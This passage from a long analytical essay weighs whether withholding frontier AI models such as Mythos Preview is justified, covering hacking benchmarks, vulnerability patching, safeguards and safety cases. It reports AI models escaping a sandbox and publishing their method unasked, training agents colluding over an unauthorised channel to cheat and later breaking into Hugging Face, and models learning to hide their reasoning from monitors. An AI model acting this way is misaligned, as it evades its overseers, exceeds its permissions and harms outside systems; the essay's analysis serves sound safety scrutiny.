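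Readers can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and the Axios article gives no test results for the internal models. Some of the people Axios spoke to work outside the companies, and "many employees" could mean a large or small share of the staff. Worried people may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

Some of the claims have support elsewhere. Anthropic's September system card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But its monitoring found no long-term deception, so the card gives stronger support to the claim that models are becoming able to hide their reasoning than to the claim that they regularly do so. Quoting an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's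 alignment lead had also warned publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that staff considered the current internal models unsafe to release.

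"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The summer's incidents support the first point, since models unavailable to the public had already broken into another company's systems.

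## Are warnings that a model is too dangerous to release exaggerated?

Some employees of AI companies fear that their employers release models too readily. Many outsiders suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger, either to advertise their models or because they have frightened themselves. Critics were already making this accusation in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and the harm that never came

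GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's later report on the decision, lists the uses it had in mind: writing fake news, impersonating people in emails, and automating abusive posts on social media.

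*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction to GPT-2 from academics in the field, who claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

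OpenAI then released four sizes of the model over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) up to 1.5 billion, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meanwhile, selected partners studied the full model and confirmed that its writing could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very difficult to detect, as described in *How to Share Dangerous AI*. But when OpenAI published the largest version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

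The restriction can't explain why no disaster followed, since anyone could download the full model after November. Even before then, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated it. Chip Huyen, an engineer quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for this reason, though it might set a precedent. GPT-2 was evidently less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, or at least less useful to people who wanted to do harm. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because convincing fake text is hard to spot, but no misuse on the scale of the original warnings came to light.

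OpenAI's decision to delay the model could still have been reasonable. If it had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, it would have expected no serious misuse 19 times out of 20, and delaying a research model that few people depended on did little harm. But OpenAI gave no such figure, so nobody can tell whether it overestimated the danger or was being cautious about a danger it considered small.

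### The charge against Mythos Preview

Critics soon compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2. Mint pointed out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when he insisted that the world needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". The security blog flyingpenguin went further in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, calling the security story "ALL marketing".

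Two prominent critics had attacked Anthropic's warnings before Mythos Preview existed. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that safe development happens in the open. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Both criticisms concern Anthropic's motives and politics, and provide no evidence about what any particular model can do.

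In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made three claims that others could check: Anthropic had made its Firefox test easier by turning off the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines malicious code), open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) could already do a fair amount of the same work, and Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He still took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed work, but he didn't see it as an immediate threat.

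The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws was not new. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. Newport called the rise in the CyberGym score, from 66.6% to 83.1%, solid but incremental progress.

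The size of that improvement depends on the test's ceiling. If the highest achievable score is 95%, as Epoch AI assumes, Mythos Preview eliminated 58% of the failures that Opus 4.6 could have avoided. That figure falls to 43% with the higher score of 74% that Epoch now records for Opus 4.6, which is still a substantial improvement for two months.

### Could weaker models find the same flaws?

The most influential evidence for the sceptics came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, described giving eight small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Most missed a subtler one that had gone unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years, but one model explained it fully.

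Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether the models could find the flaws on their own in a large body of code. He had given them the faulty function, a short section of a program, with some context and hints. Two other security companies tested models under different conditions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight attempts by each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security gave those two models code in chunks, as part of a standard review procedure.

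| Experiment | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with context and hints | Found by all 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The whole file, no hints | No complete answer | No complete answer |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Recognised by all 3 leading commercial models | Mostly incomplete answers |
| Vidoc Security | Code in chunks | Both models, 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

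The models did much better when someone had narrowed the search for them. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is easier than finding it among thousands, and all these testers knew where the flaws were because Anthropic had published them. But Opus 4.6 went from no successes on the whole OpenBSD file to three out of three with Vidoc's procedure, so a good scaffold can help narrow the search. Semgrep's failures therefore don't show that older models couldn't find these flaws.

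False alarms weaken Fort's result more. After a reader's challenge, he gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time. A programmer learns nothing from a model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one. Fort argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model because it has to filter out such errors.

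If Fort is right, Mythos Preview is less special than Anthropic suggested, but the world is no safer, because attackers could build a similar system around models they already have. His argument counts against the reason for withholding this particular model, but not against the general warning about AI and hacking.

Much of the apparent agreement among sceptics came from this one experiment. Newport counted it twice, once from Fort and once from the head of Hugging Face, who was quoting Fort. The security expert Bruce Schneier also relied on it when he called the Mythos announcement marketing. Schneier advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester.

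Results from real software are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, expected a long list of flaws from Mythos Preview but got one minor vulnerability. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. But Fort, replying to the essay, said AISLE's system later found six vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. In Firefox, a much larger program, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April.

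### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI separates discovering a flaw from exploiting it, which the argument had mixed together, and found much weaker evidence of a leap in discovery. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. These still matter because people have to check what the model reports.

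The evidence on exploitation is stronger, though Anthropic's best-known example is narrower than it sounds. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%). Alderson's *Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe* explains that the target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, not the full browser. The model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. As described earlier, almost all the successes relied on the same two bugs.

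Marcus was therefore right that the test was easier than a real attack. But the same limits applied to Opus 4.6, so the 181 successes are good evidence that Mythos Preview can do something its predecessor almost never could, even though they reveal little about how many different flaws it can exploit.

ExploitBench, a broader test, supports the same conclusion. It uses 41 flaws from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and leaves the standard protections on. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its own choosing, on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. But Mythos Preview was much more expensive to run. The security company XBOW also found Mythos Preview better at discovering flaws from source code, but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes.

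### Old tests and an old version

The first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 relied partly on saturated tests and on an early version of Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, that early version scored close to GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners scored well ahead of both.

One of the tests used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 3 of 10 runs as well. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found the two models comparable, although anyone could use GPT-5.5.

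AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. In 3 of 10 runs, it also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had completed before.

Ten runs per model are too few to establish the size of the gap. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The second simulation and Epoch's wider set of benchmarks are stronger evidence of a real difference than this one comparison. AISI's shorter hacking tasks don't show which model is better, because both models solved nearly all of the longest ones.

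AISI's simulated network, like the company network described earlier, had no active defenders, so the results don't show whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's later tests of open-weight models also had no defenders or penalties for alerts. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI models could get into a real company's systems, but not whether Mythos Preview could.

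*The AI security landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, describes the latest models as following long-term trends. It cites a forecast for general software engineering that turned out to be largely accurate. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because a model can be on trend in programming generally and ahead of it in writing exploits. But the Forum's general picture is closer to Marcus's view that Mythos Preview was an incremental improvement, not a breakthrough.

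### What a developer gains and loses

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran most of the tests and benefits if people believe the model is exceptional. Mint reported that the company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus. The $100 million of free use that Anthropic promised is little more than a day's revenue at that rate, and it probably costs Anthropic less than the list price to provide.

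The bigger loss is the revenue from customers who would have paid for the model straight away, but this may also have been small. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, Anthropic gave up little revenue by waiting. The shortage and the danger could both have been real. Anthropic's later release of a similar model with safeguards fits either explanation, because computing power and safeguards both take time to build.

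Withholding a model also has risks for the developer. Rivals can win its customers, as OpenAI could with GPT-5.5, and regulators may take the warning as a reason to restrict the whole industry. If outsiders find that the developer exaggerated, they will be slower to believe its next warning. Releasing the model also carries a commercial risk, since a major attack carried out with it would damage the developer's reputation.

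Motives are poor evidence of whether a warning is exaggerated. Anthropic would gain publicity from its warning whether the model was dangerous or ordinary. The same applies to its critics, since AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security products and Nvidia sells more chips when more people use AI. Mint thought the threat was more credible because Google, a competitor of Anthropic, was participating. But Epoch notes, in discussing the partners' reports on the model, that the partners received free use of it and are not neutral either.

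### Telling exaggeration from caution

A year without an attack after a model is withheld is almost no evidence about whether the warning was right. Nobody would see an attack if the restriction had prevented one or if there had never been any danger, so even a correct warning can look exaggerated afterwards.

A more informative test of a warning is to watch what happens when a similar model becomes available without restrictions, as GPT-2 did. The test is fair only if the developer says in advance what harm it expects, from whom and how soon. Even then, a lack of harm could mean that defenders used the delay to fix the flaws, so evaluators would need to look separately at systems that had not been updated.

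One or two warnings can't show whether a developer exaggerates. Suppose a company issues ten warnings and puts the chance of serious harm at 10% each time. If it is right about the odds, and the cases are independent, there is a 35% chance that no serious harm occurs in any of them. After 50 such warnings, that chance is only 0.5%, so if no harm had occurred, critics could fairly conclude that the company overestimates danger. Outsiders can check a developer's record this way only if it publishes its probabilities, which developers rarely do.

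Claims about ability are easier to check than claims about harm. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, 99% were still unfixed, and the company had not reported how many it had confirmed. As maintainers fix the flaws, outsiders can count how many were real and assess how severe they were. Testers can also give an older model the same code, budget and tools, without hints, and include corrected code to measure false alarms. If the older model did as well, Anthropic's claim of a leap in discovery would be wrong, even if both models were dangerous.

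A warning that a developer cannot rule out a danger is harder to test, because it remains true even if the model later proves harmless. Critics can check whether the tests were inconclusive and whether the developer then investigated further. OpenAI investigated Astra further and confirmed the danger within 25 days, which suggests that its first warning was sincere. But OpenAI made both judgements itself. An outside evaluator with the same access could better judge whether a developer was uncertain or only claimed to be.

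## Does restricting a release reduce the danger, and when can it end?

Withholding a dangerous model may do little to reduce the danger. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. This can work only if the flaws are fixed before rivals catch up and Anthropic keeps the model under control in the meantime.

### A head start for defenders

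Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which provides services that many websites run on, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them were high or critical.

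Fixes lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, roughly one for every 14 flaws. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one patch can fix several flaws and some flaws may be too minor to fix. The figures also come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

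Outsiders can't check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public record omits the fixes that partners such as Microsoft quietly make to their own software. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic replies that publishing the details before users have installed the patches would help attackers. That is a good reason for a delay, but it weakens as the months pass.

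The record for open-source software is public. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published those for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
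| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. It may have missed some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them. Still, by May several maintainers had told the company that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

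*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the discrepancy between 217 and 629 to Anthropic's ledger, where 217 findings have the status "fixed". The figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, so it measures protection better.

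VulnCheck's claim about the quality of the reports is better supported. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside security firms reviewed only about a sixth of the scanner's total findings, and Anthropic says that 94.2% of those reviewed were genuine. False alarms also take time from the people who write the patches.

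VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but a programme that got flaws fixed before attackers could use them would produce the same low number.

Patching seems to be limited more by the number of people who can check and fix flaws than by access to the best model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A head start helps more if the developer also pays for checking and fixing flaws, and Anthropic has started to support an open-source foundation that helps maintainers sort the reports they receive.

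### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so a model exactly on the trend would have matched it around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for the margin of error. The lead was shorter on easier tasks, where GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests within weeks.

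A rival's commercial model usually comes with filters and monitoring. An open-weight model is a bigger problem, because people can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. The restriction loses most of its value against attackers once an open-weight model can do the same work. This could happen before such a model matches Mythos Preview on every test, because a good system built around a weaker model can make up some of the difference, as Fort's experiment suggested.

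Anthropic's rules for reporting flaws are also evidence that the lead has become short. The company now gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because different models increasingly find the same ones. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in the ledger also rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November, though the increase was probably less sudden than it looks because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

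Thirty days may be enough for some software. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can only include patched flaws, and some of Anthropic's reports of serious flaws are still unpublished after more than 90 days. Anthropic expects to negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure, where updates are hard to install.

Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance warns that a new patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw it fixes. People who update quickly therefore gain the most from a head start, while those who update slowly may be worse off when many patches come out at once and reveal flaws in their software.

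### The model inside the company

A restricted release does not limit the developer's own use of the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test in which Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a closed environment and send a message to a researcher, Sam Bowman. The model broke out and emailed Bowman, but it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

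The break-in at Hugging Face in July was far more serious, and OpenAI had received a warning. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had accidentally set impossible tasks for models in training some weeks earlier, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

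Better isolation or a longer pause after the first incident might have prevented this, but a ban on public release would not have. The length of a release restriction is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the developer also limits its own use of the model.

Internal use can also involve many people and systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail, so a model that only its staff use could still affect billions of people. The reviewers also describe a slower danger, in which today's model weakens the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness.

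### Who gets access

In April, Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. By July it was expanding the programme to about 200, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. In October it merged the programme with another for security professionals and created three tiers:

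| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks and analysing malicious software |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control | Work with the fewest restrictions |

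Large companies got the best tool first, though many smaller ones have weaker defences. Some critics object to the concentration of power itself. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that, after the staff warnings in November, the Tennessee Holler, a progressive news outlet, asked why companies should keep control of models they consider too dangerous to release.

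Anthropic replies that its first partners maintain software that billions of people use, so fixing it protects far more people than the partners themselves. That is a good answer for browsers and operating systems, but those fixes do not protect the unusual or neglected software that a hospital or local authority may run. The Defense tier partly addresses this, since individual researchers can join after an identity check, but members need a subscription and the time to use the model well. The US government helps to vet applicants for the Specialized tier, so an electricity company in another country may need US government approval.

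Wider access also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 members and about 18% with 200. The security checks Anthropic requires can reduce that risk, but they can't keep every attacker out if every defender has access.

### From "it cannot" to "it can, but the safeguards hold"

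Anthropic offered a similar model to everyone before defenders had finished patching. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws it had reported, and Anthropic wrote that day that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. About a week later it said it intended to release the model "in the coming weeks". In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with stronger safeguards than the restricted Claude Mythos 5.

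The case for that release couldn't be an inability argument, because Anthropic had already shown what models of this class could do. It had to be an argument about safeguards:

1. The model may be able to help someone cause severe harm.
2. To get that help, an attacker must get past the filters, the monitoring and the checks on access.
3. Testers at least as skilled as the likely attackers have seldom managed this.
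4. The safeguards cover every route to the model, including theft of its files.
5. Therefore the remaining risk from misuse is low enough for a general release.

A filter that usually works is weak evidence for this conclusion, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer also has a 5% chance of catching and banning the attacker after each failure, the chance of ever getting through falls to about 17%. Identity checks matter because a ban achieves little if the attacker can open a new account.

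Testing safeguards has some of the same problems as testing ability. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 95% standard used earlier. An attacker may also later discover a trick the testers didn't know. The fourth premise can fail too. Anthropic failed to run its biological weapons filters on contractors' chats for eleven months, and testing the filters' strength would not have revealed this gap because they were not running on those chats.

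A developer has the advantage of being able to watch safeguards in use, repair them, add new ones and withdraw the model if they fail. To support the argument, it should publish how often skilled testers got past the safeguards, how much time they had, which routes of attack the safeguards cover and how quickly it detects and stops an attack. It should also say in advance what failure rate would make it restrict the model again. Outsiders could use this evidence to judge what had changed between Anthropic's statement in May and the release in June.

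If safeguards work, it matters less whether a model is just below a threshold or well above it, though safeguards don't reduce the uncertainty about which is true. The model's ability still matters somewhat, because the harm from each safeguard failure depends on what the model can do, and developers can't design a filter for an ability they don't know about.

### Safety cases and the people who check them

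A safety case is meant to make such an argument explicit enough for others to find its weak points. Google DeepMind published its case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not secretly cause severe harm, and outsiders then reviewed it, so it is a useful test of how well developers do this. DeepMind assumed that the model would need both to understand its situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, and its tests suggested that the model could not do both.

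Six reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more clearly than most developers do, but found basic information missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", said which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system, or explained who would use the model internally and for what. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case when deciding to release the model.

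They also cited two accidents to challenge its central premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single mistake in a critical system was enough to cause the damage, without anyone needing to hide anything.

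The Knight Capital example is weaker than the CrowdStrike one because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as one threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure probably cost more than that in the UK alone. DeepMind could reply that checks that would catch deliberate sabotage can miss an honest mistake. But DeepMind had assumed, with little evidence, that ordinary oversight reliably prevents severe harm, and the accidents still show that it doesn't.

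A safety case reduces uncertainty only if writing or reviewing it leads someone to gather new evidence. Otherwise it organises the existing uncertainty, which still helps decision-makers see which assumptions they are relying on. DeepMind's case depends on the model lacking dangerous capabilities, so it will stop holding as models improve. A case built on safeguards could last longer, but it would need revising whenever the safeguards or the model changed.

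The review also shows why outsiders may need to work inside the company. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished documents. METR had more access to Anthropic, but only ten working days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Fable 5.1 was released less than three months after Fable 5, so a three-month review of one model might end after its successor was out.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its models, logs and staff, could start much earlier. They could check whether filters were running, read the incident reports and ask why the company had resumed training after an apparent warning. If the evaluator were free to publish, this would reduce the public's uncertainty about what the developer knows. It would do less to reduce the developer's own uncertainty, because an evaluator looking at a saturated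 test has the same perfect score to interpret as everyone else. An evaluator who can demand new tests may find out more.

Evaluators who have access may still lack independence. They may come to share the assumptions of company staff after months of working with them, and a company that can end the arrangement has some power over what they report. Unless someone can act on their findings, evaluators may only document a bad decision. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that developers agree on how to challenge each other's safety cases by the time a model is first used. If "first used" includes use by the developer's own staff, this would cover the period when staff can use the model but its release is restricted.

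### A common limit on development

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the more ambitious proposal that developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

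He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

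The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives OpenAI's measurements on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model 0.76. Pachocki links values below 0.8 to major advances in hacking and mathematics, and expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the recent model, and he expects the next abilities at about 2.0.

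Unlike a saturated test, this measure can still separate strong models from stronger ones, because it can keep falling after a model has answered every question in a benchmark correctly. But it has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki acknowledges that he doesn't know where it is.

But perplexity doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear at 0.70. Two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in ability, because writing out its reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models more dangerous by training them to reason better or use tools. Because developers train and test on different data, their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's code would be a poor basis for a shared rule, since no rival could run the test and OpenAI's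 models may be better at predicting its style of code.

A limit on development would cover models that a restricted release doesn't, including those that no customer ever uses. It would manage the uncertainty by keeping models from becoming more capable while research catches up. Only meeting the milestone could reduce the uncertainty, and only if developers had agreed beforehand on how to test whether they had met it. Altman backed the proposal, but Exame notes that no agreement between companies was announced with it. If only one developer kept to the limit, it would slow the development of its own models and leave its rivals free to overtake it.
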